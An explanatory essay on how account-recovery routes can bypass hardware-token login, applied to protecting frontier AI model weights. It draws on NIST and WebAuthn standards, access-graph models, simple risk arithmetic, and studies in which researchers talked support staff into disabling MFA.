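# When account recovery is weaker than the second factor: what it means for protecting frontier model weights

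## Second factors, account recovery and what protects model weights

Account recovery is the procedure by which someone who has lost a means of logging in regains access and enrols a new one. Most people know it as the "forgotten password" link. It matters much more at a company that develops frontier AI models and guards them with hardware tokens, small physical devices that each hold a secret key and use it to prove identity at login. If such a company requires a token to reach its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), an employee who loses the token needs account recovery to regain access.

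The company has to let the employee back in without the token, and an impostor can try to supply whatever it accepts instead. Many consumer services use email fallback, which lets anyone who can read the account's email remove or replace the second factor. An AI lab may not use email fallback, but it still needs some way to recover accounts. The outcome to avoid is a silent bypass, in which an intruder uses recovery to get in without the token and neither the account's owner nor a reviewer notices in time to stop it.

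### The kinds of login factor

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the current login standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts proofs of identity into three kinds: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a phone or a token; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires at least two different kinds, so two passwords do not count.

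In NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, "something you have" includes a printed list of single-use codes, a phone that receives a code by text message, an app that generates fresh codes, and a token that performs cryptography. With the first three, the user typically types a code into a web page. If the page is fake, whoever runs it can pass the code to the real site within seconds and log in as the user. This attack, called phishing, works however random the code is, so NIST does not count any typed code as phishing-resistant. It reserves the term for protocols that keep login secrets from an impostor site "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant".

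NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device, and the fingerprint usually serves to unlock the token. A PIN can also unlock it. The PIN stays on the user's own equipment, and NIST requires the token to stop working after at most ten wrong entries in a row. A token of this kind supplies two factors, so someone who finds it cannot log in with it alone.

NIST also grades login strength on three authentication assurance levels (AAL1 to AAL3). At AAL3, the highest, the login must resist phishing and the secret key must be stored in hardware that cannot export it.

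### How a hardware token logs someone in

A token relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key makes digital signatures, which the public key can check but not make. The main web standard for using such keys is WebAuthn. Its latest version is *Web Authentication* (2026), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. When a user registers a token with a site, the token creates a new key pair for that site alone. It keeps the private key, and the site's server stores the public key with the user's account.

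1. The server generates a random number, the challenge, at least 16 bytes long so that nobody can guess it, and sends it to the user's browser.
2. The browser bundles the challenge with the address of the site it is actually connected to, and passes a digest of the bundle to the token along with the site's name.
3. The token looks for a key that it created for that site. The user approves the login by touching the token, and enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint if the site requires one.
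4. The token signs, and the browser returns the signature to the server.
5. The server finds the public key on file and checks the signature. It also checks that the challenge is the one it sent and that the address is its own.

Suppose an employee follows a link to a perfect copy of the company's login page at a slightly different address. Even if the employee is fooled, the browser reports the copy's real address, and the token has no key for that address and cannot sign. If a faulty token signed anyway, the server would detect the wrong address in step 5 and reject the login. The random challenge protects against a different attack, in which someone records a login and replays it later. The replay fails because the old signature doesn't match the new challenge.

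Some government smart cards tie the signature to the specific encrypted connection as well. NIST considers this more secure than tying the signature to the site's name, because it protects even against an impostor with a certificate in the real site's name. Both methods meet NIST's requirement for phishing resistance.

The signature proves that the person logging in has the token whose public key is on file, but the cryptography cannot establish that the right person's key is on file. W3C says later logins resist an attacker in the middle, assuming the registration was secure. It leaves each site to decide how users prove who they are before registering a token. In its example, the user may already have logged in with an old-fashioned password or by "other means acceptable" to the site.

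A successful account recovery ends in a registration. If an impostor gets the server or its administrator to register a new public key under an employee's name, the impostor's own token will pass every check listed above, without the impostor having to break or even touch the employee's token.

### Why every such system needs recovery

Tokens are strong partly because the private key generally never leaves the token, but this makes it worse when people lose one. W3C defines no way to back up the key, so losing a token means losing every key on it. A user who registered only one token may have no way back into the account.

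Users need account recovery less often if they have a spare token. W3C recommends that sites let users register several tokens, and the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes this kind of login, puts the same advice first. Where spares are not feasible, its second choice is to repeat the identity check from when the user joined. Some users with access to spares will still need recovery, because a stolen bag can contain both tokens and a new employee may not yet have registered a second.

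NIST sets separate rules for account recovery and login. To recover an account, the user may present a recovery code saved in advance, receive a new code at an address already on file, get one through a trusted associate, or repeat part of the identity check. The acceptable methods depend on how strong the account's login is and how thoroughly the organisation first checked the person's identity. After recovery, the user can enrol a new token. NIST generally assumes that someone else has the lost token, and requires the organisation to disable it promptly. The organisation must also notify the account's owner after every recovery. This is the basic defence against an intruder using recovery to bypass the login unnoticed, but it works only if the notice reaches the owner somewhere the intruder does not control.

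*Web password recovery* (Al Maqbali and Mitchell, 2018) divides recovery into requesting it, validating the request, and setting a new password. The same steps apply to tokens with little change. Validation is the difficult step, because a system that requires a token at login must use something else to validate the request when the token is lost.

Saxe (2021) argues in *Account Recovery (v3)* that recovery must be at least as secure as the normal login, or people will use it as the normal login. Saxe gives the example of an online portal for a family's shares. Saxe could never remember the password, and so got in through recovery every year by entering a mother-in-law's maiden name and a wife's date of birth. The portal did not ask for a new password afterwards or notify the account holder, and anyone who knew the name and date could have done the same. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Account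 Recovery Best Practices* (2019) likewise advises against recovery options that are weaker than the token, because they reduce the token's value.

The strict rule can keep legitimate users waiting, though. Saxe describes a three-way trade-off between security, privacy and continuity of access, and says that employers usually care most about continuity and security. Those two conflict when an engineer loses a token on a work trip close to a deadline. NIST says recovery is rare enough for people to tolerate inconvenience and, in some cases, a long wait. That seems right for an account that can reach model weights. But the rule is harder to follow when a senior colleague in a hurry asks for access, and an impostor will very likely pose as one.

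### Why email became the usual channel

Al Maqbali and Mitchell point out that someone who forgets a password in an office can walk over to a system administrator, who recognises them and issues a new one. A website with millions of users has no such administrator, but it has an email address for nearly every user, collected at sign-up.

Li, Wang and Sun, in *Email as a Master Key*, give several reasons why sites settled on email for account recovery. Users can manage almost all their accounts from one place, sites can build it easily, and the email provider takes on much of the responsibility for security. As van der Horst and Seamons explain in *Simple Authentication for the Web*, the provider checks the user's identity on the site's behalf, and the site trusts the provider to deliver the message to the right person. They also cite Simson Garfinkel, who argued in 2003 that the wide use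 of the practice was evidence that the risks were manageable, particularly as the alternatives cost more than many sites could afford.

That was a reasonable argument about ordinary websites in 2003. But Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, noted on its public wiki that it has an awkward consequence. If an email can reset a password, the password is in effect shorthand for control of the mailbox. The same is true of a second factor that an email can remove, and on many services control of the mailbox is enough to get into the account.

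Even the current US standard, from NIST, allows recovery codes to be sent by email, although it forbids this for login codes. Access to a mailbox may therefore help someone recover an account that they could not log in to with an emailed code, subject to the further conditions NIST sets for stronger accounts.

An AI lab is more like the office than the website, because it knows its staff and can ask them to come to a desk with a badge. Its mailboxes may also require the same token as everything else, in which case an employee without a token could not read a recovery email. So the recovery channel at a lab may well be a help desk, a telephone call or a manager who vouches for the employee, and remote work makes these more likely. For each channel, as for email, the question is what an impostor would have to control to pass.

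### What model weights are, and why theft is final

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are, for practical purposes, the product of all the computing time, data and research that went into the model. They are stored in one or more files, and a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive that anyone can buy in a shop.

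Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's user accounts, usage limits or monitoring, and can train it further to remove its refusals. The developer can cancel a stolen password, disable a lost token, or cut off a customer who misuses the model through its website, but it cannot disable a stolen copy of the weights, because the copy does not depend on anything the developer controls. A recovery process that fails once, for an hour, can therefore do permanent damage, and a notification the next morning is too late if the copying has finished.

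In *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic argues that labs should protect frontier models to a level "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". Its main proposal is two-party control, a rule that no one can perform a sensitive action without a second person's approval. In Anthropic's version, nobody has standing access to critical systems, and an employee who needs access must give a colleague a business reason and receives access only for a limited time. This helps against a single stolen login, since the attacker still needs another employee's approval. It helps much less if the attacker can take over the second account through the same recovery channel.

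### What a lab must be able to recover

The most familiar case is recovering a person's login. The employee and the account both exist, and the task is to reconnect them with a new token.

Emergency access to a system is a different problem. Most organisations log staff in through an identity provider, a central system that confirms their identity to all the others. If it fails, nobody can log in with their token, including the engineers who would repair it. Two-party control can also block an urgent fix at night, when there is no second person to approve it. Organisations therefore keep some form of break-glass access, which bypasses the normal login or approval process and is meant to be rare, logged and reviewed. This access may not be assigned to a particular employee, so the organisation needs a separate way to check who is using it.

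*SoK* (2026), a survey of key recovery in finance and cryptoassets, separates schemes that restore the same secret from schemes that issue a new credential. Replacing a token issues a new credential, and nobody needs the old private key, which is permanently lost. But data that a lab has encrypted can be opened only with the original key or an equivalent, so a lab that loses the key has to restore it from a backup or from shares that several people hold. The backup or shares have to be created before the key is lost, and a thief can target them for as long as they exist.

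A lab can encrypt its stored weights so that someone who steals the disk can't read them without the key. It can keep the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. If the lab loses every copy of the key, it also loses the encrypted weights, unless another readable copy survives. If a thief gets both the key and the encrypted file, changing the key afterwards doesn't protect the stolen copy. A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder with enough control of that computer may not need the key at all.

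A signing key is used to prove that software, a login pass or a model file comes from its stated source and hasn't been altered, but it doesn't keep the contents secret. Other systems check the signature with the matching public key, much as a server does with a token. Losing a signing key is usually only a nuisance, because old signatures still check out and the lab can create a new pair of keys and tell its systems to trust the new public key. The lab therefore has less reason to keep a backup that someone might steal. Theft is far more serious, because the thief can sign a doctored update that the lab's own machines will install. If the key belongs to the identity provider, the thief can produce a login pass in any employee's name, and a system that checks only the signature will accept it without requiring a token.

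## Listing every way in and finding the weakest

A forged login pass, an emergency account and a help desk that replaces tokens are all ways around the same hardware token. A lab may have a different team responsible for each, so an assessor needs to consider them together. Blessing and colleagues (2024) write in *Web Authentication in the Age of End-to-End Encryption* that, from an attacker's perspective, "there is no distinction between authentication and recovery".

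The ways into someone's accounts can be combined in a graph, meaning a set of points joined by lines. Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues introduced the first formal version in *User Account Access Graphs* (2019). They argued that nobody can find these weaknesses by examining each account separately, because the weaknesses come from the links between accounts. Their graphs cover accounts, devices, credentials, keys and documents, as well as physical things such as letterboxes, since someone who can open a letterbox can read a code that arrives by post.

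### Drawing the routes

Each vertex, or point, in the graph is something a person can have access to, such as an account, a phone or a password. An arrow runs from one vertex to another if access to the first helps someone gain access to the second. Formally, the graph is G = (V, E, C), where V is the set of vertices, E is the set of arrows, C is a set of colours, and each arrow has a start, an end and a colour. Each colour of arrow leading into a vertex marks a separate route to it. A person needs everything on a route (AND) but only one of the routes (OR).

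*I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a locked phone, where opening it takes the phone itself and either a fingerprint or a PIN. In its diagram, the arrows from the phone and the fingerprint are one colour, and a second pair of arrows, from the phone and the PIN, are another.

An assessor can start from the action that matters, such as copying the weights, and work backwards, listing the accounts that can perform it and the routes into each. These routes include normal login and may also include recovery, a reset by an administrator, a session left open on a laptop, and emergency access. Some depend on a mailbox or an administrator's account, which has routes of its own, so the assessor keeps tracing back until only physical objects, memorised secrets and people's decisions remain.

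Take an imaginary account with these rules:

- account = (token AND PIN) OR mailbox OR administrator
- mailbox = (password AND phone) OR printed code
- administrator = (administrator's token AND administrator's PIN) OR help desk

The first line looks reassuring to anyone who knows that the mailbox and the administrator both log in with two factors. Substituting the other two lines into it gives the full list:

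- account = (token AND PIN) OR (password AND phone) OR printed code OR (administrator's token AND administrator's PIN) OR help desk

Two of the five routes need only one thing each, a piece of paper for one and a help-desk agent who believes the caller for the other. Hammann and colleagues use the term "access set" for a minimal combination of things that is enough to get in, however many steps that takes.

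Working backwards from an account sometimes leads back to the same account. Hammann and colleagues interviewed 20 people and drew a graph of each person's accounts, and seven of the graphs had at least one loop. Three of the loops were pairs of mailboxes that could each recover the other, so both mailboxes were only as safe as the one that was easier to break into.

The routes can also run through other companies. Buccafurri, De Angelis and colleagues (2024) model these links as dependencies in *Enforcing security policies on interacting authentication systems*. If system A relies on B for recovery, and B relies on C, then A also depends on C. They cite a well-known takeover of a Gmail account. Its recovery relied on a mailbox at Apple, and Apple accepted as proof of identity part of a card number that Amazon showed to logged-in customers. The missing control was a check on whether other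 companies kept that proof secret. A company with strict login rules can therefore be "unexpectedly weak" because of other companies' rules.

A graph also goes out of date when users or intruders add or remove credentials. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to track these changes. They matter for recovery because an intruder who gets in briefly may be able to register a new token and use the normal login from then on. Most of the published examples concern individuals, although *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* (Radomirović, 2025) describes the model as suitable for organisations.

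### What access graphs show about real recovery settings

Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, applied access graphs to 94 Google accounts and 91 Apple accounts. In January 2023 they asked the owners, about half in the United States and half in Germany, to log in and report which login and recovery methods were switched on. Software then turned each set of answers into a graph.

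The researchers scored hardware such as a security key as high, text-message codes and authenticator apps as medium, and passwords as low. When several methods are all required (an AND), the combination takes the highest score among them, because an intruder has to get past every one. When any one method is enough (an OR), it takes the lowest score, because the intruder can choose the weakest.

No Google account scored high, and most scored low. Two participants used a security key, but an account could score high only if it had a security key and no recovery methods. Recovery email was the main reason for the low scores, because 76 of the 94 accounts had it.

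That result depends heavily on the assumption that every recovery mailbox was weak. Büttner and Gruschka couldn't inspect the mailboxes, so they scored them all low as a worst case. The study shows how a weak mailbox would limit an account's security, but not how many of the mailboxes were weak. A mailbox that requires a hardware token and has no easier recovery route of its own would score high and leave the account's score unchanged. An assessor at a lab can check the routes into the mailbox itself, which Büttner and Gruschka couldn't do.

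The study also left out recovery through Apple's customer service, because access graphs can't easily represent it. A lab's help desk is similarly hard to score, because the result depends on an agent's judgement. It still belongs on the graph, even if its score is a very rough estimate.

### Putting numbers on the routes

Scores of low, medium and high help to find the weakest route, but they do not show how much an improvement would help. For that, an assessor needs rough probabilities. Let p1 be the chance that an intruder gets in by one route within a year, and p2 the chance for another route. If the two are independent, the chance that both routes hold is (1 − p1)(1 − p2). The chance that at least one fails is therefore:

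P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Each additional route adds another factor to the multiplication. An intruder must pass every step of a single route, so the assessor multiplies the chances of passing each step, again assuming the steps are independent.

The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real service or lab. The example starts with a token route that has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year and an email recovery route that has a 2% chance.

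| Arrangement | Token route | Email route | Either route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token with email recovery | 0.1% | 2% | about 2.1% |
| Token ten times better | 0.01% | 2% | about 2.0% |
| Original token; email recovery also needs an independent approval that fails 5% of the time | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 0.2% |
| Same approval, but the request goes to the same mailbox | 0.1% | 2% | about 2.1% |

Even a perfect token would leave the email route's 2% risk. Requiring independent approval cuts the total risk to about a tenth of its current level without any change to the token, because it reduces the email route's risk from 2% to 0.1% (2% × 5%). The gain disappears if the approval request goes to the mailbox the intruder already controls, because the intruder can then approve it.

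The number of accounts matters too, because each one that can reach the weights is another way in. If 50 people have such accounts, the accounts fail independently, and each has a 2.1% chance of being breached in a year, the chance that an intruder gets into at least one that year is about 65%. If each account's chance is 0.2%, the total is about 10%. Removing access from people who don't need it also lowers the total.

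Nobody outside a lab is likely to have good estimates of these probabilities, and the lab may not either. The calculation is still useful for comparing improvements. The better token adds almost no security here as long as the email route is much weaker than the token, whether the email route's true probability is 1% or 5%.

### Safeguards that fail together

The formula assumes independence, and how much that matters depends on whether the assessor is combining alternatives or layers. For two alternative routes, the total probability always lies between the larger of the two probabilities and their sum. In the example, that range is 2.0% to 2.1%, so the assumption barely matters.

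The range is much wider when an intruder must pass two steps. Suppose the mailbox fails 2% of the time and the approval fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, an intruder passes both 0.1% of the time. If every intruder who takes the mailbox also gets the approval, that rises to 2%, twenty times as high. Checking whether the layers are independent may therefore be more useful than refining the estimate for each one.

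Partial overlap also raises the failure rate substantially. Suppose that in one in five mailbox takeovers, the intruder also gains control of the approver's account, and that the approval still fails 5% of the time in the other four. The email route then fails about 0.5% of the time, and the total rises from 0.2% to nearly 0.6%.

To find these shared causes, the assessor traces each step in the graph back to its starting points and looks for any that appear twice. If the approval depends on the mailbox, "mailbox AND approval" becomes "mailbox AND mailbox", which is just "mailbox".

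Büttner and Gruschka analyse a similar case in which the owner logs in with a memorised password and a code from either a tablet or a phone, and can recover the account with the phone alone. The ways in are (memory AND (tablet OR phone)) OR phone, which simplifies to (memory AND tablet) OR phone. Anyone who can use the phone can therefore get in without the password, even though the settings page would list two factors and a recovery method.

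The same overlap can lock the owner out. In the survey, 10 Google users and 17 Apple users could lose their accounts by losing a single item, which was their main phone in 26 of the 27 cases. Büttner and Gruschka note that Facebook did not let people use one phone number for both the second factor and recovery, while LinkedIn automatically turned on both uses when someone added a number.

In an organisation, the shared cause could be a help desk that can reset both the employee's account and the approver's. It could also be one administrator, one identity provider, or one building where several people keep their shares of a key.

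### How far the weakest-link saying holds

An account with alternative routes in is roughly as secure as its weakest route. In the example, the email route accounts for nearly all of the 2.1%, so strengthening anything else is mostly wasted effort. But considering only the weakest route understates the risk when there are many. Ten independent routes at 2% each give a combined risk of about 18%, even though none is weaker than the others. Büttner and Gruschka's scoring has the same limitation, because an account with ten low-scoring routes gets the same score as an account with one.

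The saying is wrong when an intruder must pass every layer. The approval in the example fails 5% of the time, so it is a weaker safeguard than the mailbox, yet adding it removes about nine-tenths of the risk. *Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) reports a similar effect from a search for the best ways to combine credentials, given the chances that the owner loses each one or an attacker obtains it. Adding an easily guessed answer, such as a pet's name, to the strong keys of a cryptocurrency wallet could make failure less likely by orders of magnitude. The answer has to be used alongside the strong keys, because as a recovery question on its own it would give an attacker another way in.

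More layers also give the rightful owner more ways to fail. An account that needs two credentials keeps out a thief who has only one, but it also locks out an owner who loses either. Mouallem and Eyal prove that for any two different rules about which credentials are required (leaving out those that accept everyone or no one), each succeeds in some case where the other fails. No rule is therefore best in every situation, and the choice depends on how likely loss and theft are. A lab that adds an approval to recovery should expect more delays, and an assessor should ask what staff do when nobody is available to approve. If they have an informal workaround, it belongs on the graph as another route.

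The weakest route also depends on who is attacking. Hammann and colleagues say an account has a "backdoor" for a given attacker if that attacker can get in with the help of a recovery method but not through normal login alone. They tested their participants' accounts against four attackers: one who could intercept text messages, one who could obtain passwords, one who could guess weak secrets and one who could steal devices. Many accounts had a backdoor for the attacker who could intercept text messages, but none had one for the attacker who could guess weak secrets, partly because security questions were often only one step in a longer recovery process.

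The saying fits mass crime even less well. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) observes that most internet users escape harm each year despite obvious weak points, and argues that this is because mass attackers need to make a profit on average. A dog's name might open the occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, likewise argues that trying to stop every possible attack is the wrong model for ordinary users, although appropriate in "high-assurance settings".

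Frontier model weights seem to belong in the high-assurance group. An attacker who wants one lab's weights doesn't need a method that works on a million people, and may be willing to spend months targeting a single employee. Research into mass fraud is therefore weak evidence that a lab can ignore an awkward, rarely used recovery route.

The approval's 5% failure rate assumes that the attacker is an outsider who has to deceive the approver. If the approver is the attacker, the approval fails every time. An assessor should therefore repeat the exercise for at least an outsider with a stolen mailbox, someone with a stolen device, and a member of staff who can approve or reset accounts.

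### Three checks for a silent bypass

Recovery has to work for people who have lost their token, so a route that avoids the token is not always a silent bypass. An assessor can tell the difference by asking whether each route skips the token, who is told, and whether there is time to stop it.

Login records alone may not show whether an intruder skipped the token, because an intruder who has registered a new one will look like a normal user. The assessor needs to know when each person registered their token, what proof they gave at the time, and whether they used the old token to do so.

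The assessor can check whether notices to the account owner go somewhere out of the intruder's reach by adding their destination to the graph and seeing whether the route being tested also leads there. Saxe recommends sending notices through every channel the user has agreed to. When an account's email address or phone number changes, the notice should also go to the old one. Saxe would also notify the owner of both failed and successful recovery attempts, and of changes to the people who can vouch for the owner.

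Even if a notice arrives, the employee may not act on it. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), researchers sent some participants an unexpected notice of a login that looked like an attacker's. The notice contained all the information they needed, but they were confused and struggled to decide what to do. Blessing and colleagues cite research in which only about a quarter of password warnings led people to change their passwords. These were ordinary users, and a lab's trained staff may do better. Still, it seems unwise to rely on the employee alone when the lab could also alert a security team that knows how to respond.

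The lab has to notice the account recovery, understand it and cut off access before the intruder can do the damage. For example, copying two terabytes of weights takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and less than half an hour at ten. If recovery gives immediate access to the files, the lab has no longer than that to react.

A waiting period can give the user time to object. *Interactive Multi-Credential Authentication* (Maram, Kelkar and Eyal, 2024) studies systems that notify the user of an action and allow a period to abort it. It also proposes "sticky" messages for security notifications, because an intruder who controls a mailbox can usually delete an ordinary message. Mouallem and Eyal show that, in their model, exchanging messages with the user adds no security unless delivery has a time limit, because without one the system can never tell whether an objection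 is still on its way.

If a lab gives employees a waiting period in which to abort a recovery of their account, that period has to be longer than they might reasonably be out of contact, including overnight or on a flight. The recovery also goes ahead if the owner doesn't respond, so an intruder can succeed by choosing a time when the owner is away. If a named person has to approve the recovery, it doesn't go ahead without a response, though the real employee may wait longer.

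## What tests of real account recovery found

An access graph often includes a support team, and settings pages don't show what proof that team will accept. The simplest way to find out is to report a lost second factor and ask for help. In *We've Disabled MFA for You*, Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) opened accounts on 71 websites in August and September 2022 and did this. They got back into 37 of the accounts, and for 26 of those, access to the account's mailbox was enough.

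Before the experiment, the researchers read the public help pages of 1,303 websites, including these 71. The study therefore covers both the sites' published guidance on recovery and what their staff do.

### What the help pages describe

The researchers started from 2fa.directory, a volunteer-maintained list of popular websites and the second factors they accept. They removed duplicates, unreachable sites, sites in languages other than English and German, and 512 sites that offered no MFA. Two researchers then read the remaining sites' help pages as a locked-out user would, without logging in.

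The table shows the main recovery routes found for all the sites and for the 179 that accept hardware tokens. A site can appear in several rows, but the typical site described only one route.

| Recovery route in the help pages | All 1,303 sites | 179 sites that accept hardware tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the site's support team | 37.7% | 31.8% |
| Backup codes saved in advance | 34.6% | 39.7% |
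| Contact a local administrator | 12.2% | 33.5% |
| Set up another second factor | 11.5% | 39.1% |
| Backup email address | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Photo or official ID | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| No recovery documented | 24.6% | 13.4% |

The right-hand column needs some care, because these sites usually accept other second factors too and the recovery routes are not necessarily for a lost token. Administrators appear much more often in that column, probably because more of these services have organisations as customers. These administrator routes are the closest the survey comes to an AI lab's situation, but a help page that refers users to their administrator doesn't show what the administrator will check.

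Only 3.8% of the sites named a backup email address, but email fallback may be more common than that. The most common entry was "contact support", which doesn't specify what the support team will accept as proof of identity. If the team removes the second factor for anyone who writes from the registered address, the site effectively allows email fallback.

No site listed a hardware token as its recovery method, although some advised users to register a spare. Most sites that accepted tokens let people use one only together with another kind of second factor. Amft and colleagues did not find this requirement for any other method. If such a site accepts either factor at login, an intruder can attack the other factor instead of the token.

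### What happened when the researchers asked for help

For the experiment, the researchers chose 28 of the highest-ranked sites, another 27 sites at random, and 16 by hand. The hand-picked sites included some that sold security products and some with unusual recovery rules, such as a fixed waiting time or a requirement that colleagues vouch for the user.

The researchers opened a free account on each site and switched on whichever second factor was listed first. They set up a recovery method only if the site told them to. A week later they tried to log in without the second factor or any backup codes. If the site had an automated recovery process, they followed it. Otherwise they wrote to support, saying that a thief had taken a backpack with their phone and wallet. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers told every site about it afterwards. Four sites asked to withdraw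 and are not among the 71.

They recovered 37 accounts, lost 30 and received no answer about the other four. Access to the mailbox was enough to recover 26 accounts, including six that used an emailed code as the second factor. For most of the other 20, support staff asked them to confirm the request from the registered address and then switched MFA off.

Support staff on four sites restored access after the first message, without asking any questions. On ten others, the researchers had to show some knowledge of the account, such as its creation date, the name of their organisation, or their usual location and internet provider. These questions add less protection than they appear to, because much of the information was public or easy to guess, and some of it, such as the creation date, was in the mailbox.

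Three sites switched MFA off after a waiting period of 3 to 14 days. They sent several reminders so the real owner could object, but the reminders went to the account's main mailbox, where an intruder could delete them.

The 30 lost accounts are weaker evidence of good security than they look. Thirteen sites asked for documents such as an identity card or a bank receipt, which the researchers chose not to send. Six had no support channel for users with free accounts. Only ten of the 71 sites refused because they insisted on the original second factor or the recovery method the user had set up. An impostor with a convincing forgery might have recovered some of the thirteen accounts that required documents. Many of these sites know little more about a user than a name and an email address, so they have almost nothing to check a document against. The paper also cites the Chaos Computer Club,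 a German hackers' association, which defeated video identity checks in 2022.

Backup codes made little difference. The researchers had saved codes for 39 accounts but pretended to have lost them, and they still got into 22. Their message had mentioned only a phone and a wallet, so a support agent could reasonably have asked them to use a backup code. Only ten sites brought up the recovery method already on file, and one of those disabled MFA anyway when the researchers replied that the codes were gone too. A settings page for such an account would list the second factor and the backup code as the ways in, but the researchers could also get in through the mailbox.

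Support teams also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that an account was barely used. Some argued that letting the person back in could do no harm, while others suggested opening a new account. Sites that are useless without payment details were no stricter than the rest, since the researchers recovered half of those accounts. Sites that require a postal address may have been stricter, with a third recovered, though the numbers are small.

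### Approving one's own request

Two sites meant for businesses assume that an account has an owner and several team members, and they require the owner's approval before support removes a member's second factor. The researchers' accounts had only one user, who was both member and owner. They received the message asking the owner to allow or refuse the request in the same mailbox as the correspondence about the request, and they allowed it.

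This is two-party control in form only. The process didn't check that the approver was a different person from the requester and was asked through a different channel. A separate channel isn't enough, because one person can control two mailboxes.

Amft and colleagues suggest that this may be an edge case, but they also point out that it could leave administrators less protected than ordinary users. In the notation of the access graphs:

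- member = member's mailbox AND owner's approval
- owner = owner's mailbox AND owner's approval

If the owner approves recovery by email, anyone who controls the owner's mailbox can give that approval. An intruder who takes the mailbox gets the most powerful account on the team and can then approve recovery for everyone else. A larger organisation can have the same problem if it has only one administrator, or only one available at the time. Its recovery rules therefore need to state who approves an approver's own recovery, and what happens when no one is available to do so.

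### Written rules and actual practice

No site's documentation perfectly matched what the researchers experienced. Even for the list of second factors and recovery methods a site offers, only nine of the 71 sites had help pages that matched the researchers' findings.

Some of the differences affected security directly. Nine sites let the researchers back in after explicitly warning that they would not. Sixteen sites gave such a warning during MFA setup, and 13 gave one in their documentation. Some sites may have done both, so the total is between 16 and 29, and the nine sites that let the researchers back in were between about a third and just over half of those that gave a warning.

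Mismatches in the other direction hurt only the user. The researchers lost six accounts without any warning that this could happen.

Sites probably depart from their documented procedures for mundane reasons. Help pages go out of date, and support staff handle unusual requests case by case. An agent who gets a polite message from someone who seems to be the owner has good reason to help, and no obvious way to know that the help page describes a different procedure. The paper recommends that sites follow their documented procedure, because every undocumented exception gives attackers a way in that users don't know about.

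For an outside assessor, a strict written rule is evidence of what an organisation intends, but these figures suggest it is fairly weak evidence of what staff will do under pressure. However, a website has less reason to enforce such a rule for an empty free account than a company has for its most valuable files.

### How far the results apply to hardware tokens

Only one of the 71 accounts used a hardware token. The others used a mobile app (49), text messages (15) or email (6). It may not matter much which factor the user has lost, because a support agent can switch MFA off without having to defeat it. But sites that support tokens could also be more careful about recovery, and one account is too few to tell.

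The six accounts that used email as the second factor inflate the results, because the researchers kept access to their mailbox and so never lost that factor. Excluding those six, the researchers recovered 31 of the 65 accounts they had locked themselves out of, and email was enough for 20 of the 65 (31%).

The researchers could recover 26 of 71 accounts (37%) with email alone. Other studies sometimes quote a higher figure. *The 2FA Illusion*, by Wang, Arora and Reiter, gives 52.1% for email alone, but that is the share of accounts recovered by any means.

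Because the researchers kept access to the mailbox, the experiment tested only an intruder who already controls the victim's email, and did not measure how hard it is to gain that control. The researchers also knew their passwords, though someone with the mailbox can often reset them. As the real owners, they could truthfully answer questions about where they usually logged in, whereas a stranger would have to find out or guess the answers.

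The free accounts could bias the results either way. Paying customers may get more attentive support, and they have invoices to prove who they are. But one support team restored access because the account was empty, and might have hesitated if it had not been. The researchers also had to leave out sites that demanded official ID or a contract at sign-up, such as banks, which may have some of the strictest recovery processes. They do not treat the 71 sites as representative of the web. Still, the success rate was about half in each of the three groups, which makes it less likely that the hand-picked sites drove the result.

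### Other tests of the same kind

In *Adventures in Recovery Land*, Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023) ran a very similar test on 78 popular services. They also kept access to the mailbox and did without backup codes, and they regained access to 52.6% of the accounts, against 52.1% for Amft and colleagues. The two figures are so close partly by luck. Both groups tested popular sites, possibly some of the same ones, and both had the advantage of keeping the mailbox. Still, the agreement suggests that the first result did not come from one team's particular choice of sites or way of writing to support.

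The 78 services asked for several kinds of proof, including personal details, an uploaded ID, facts about the account and access to email. Gerlitz and colleagues found no common practice at any stage. During setup, 28 services never mentioned that a user might lose the second factor, and only about a fifth required users to set up a backup. At the login screen, 14 offered neither a link to help nor a suggestion to use a backup. This is mainly a usability problem, but it also weakens security, because users who find no set procedure end up writing to a general support address, where the staff have to improvise.

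Recovery can also be weak when no human is involved. Rao, Sonkeri and colleagues (2025), in *Lost & Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, audited automated recovery on 22 popular websites that support MFA. They tried recovery from accounts in different states, for example with and without a confirmed recovery address, and from both familiar and new devices. Every site had at least one weakness. They group the 15 weaknesses they found into three classes:

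- Design flaws are mistakes in the logic of the system. Some sites used a recovery address that the user had never confirmed, so a typing error at sign-up could give a stranger the means to recover the account. Some left existing sessions open after a recovery, so the owner stayed logged in and had no reason to suspect anything.
- Security policy weaknesses are rules that are missing, too lax or too strict. The most relevant here is a site that requires a second factor at login and does not ask for it during recovery. Another is a recovery code that stays valid for a week.
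- Missing best practices are familiar precautions that a site has not applied to recovery. Some sites did not alert the owner to every change in the security settings. Some demanded a fresh login before a user could change a second factor, but not before a change to the recovery address.

A site could count as having "at least one weakness" for anything from skipping MFA altogether to not prompting users to look at their activity log, so the result doesn't mean that an intruder could have taken over accounts on all 22 sites. It is more useful as a list of things to look for. Rao and colleagues add that vulnerability scans and conventional penetration tests mostly don't cover such weaknesses. An organisation can therefore pass a competent penetration test without anyone having examined its recovery process.

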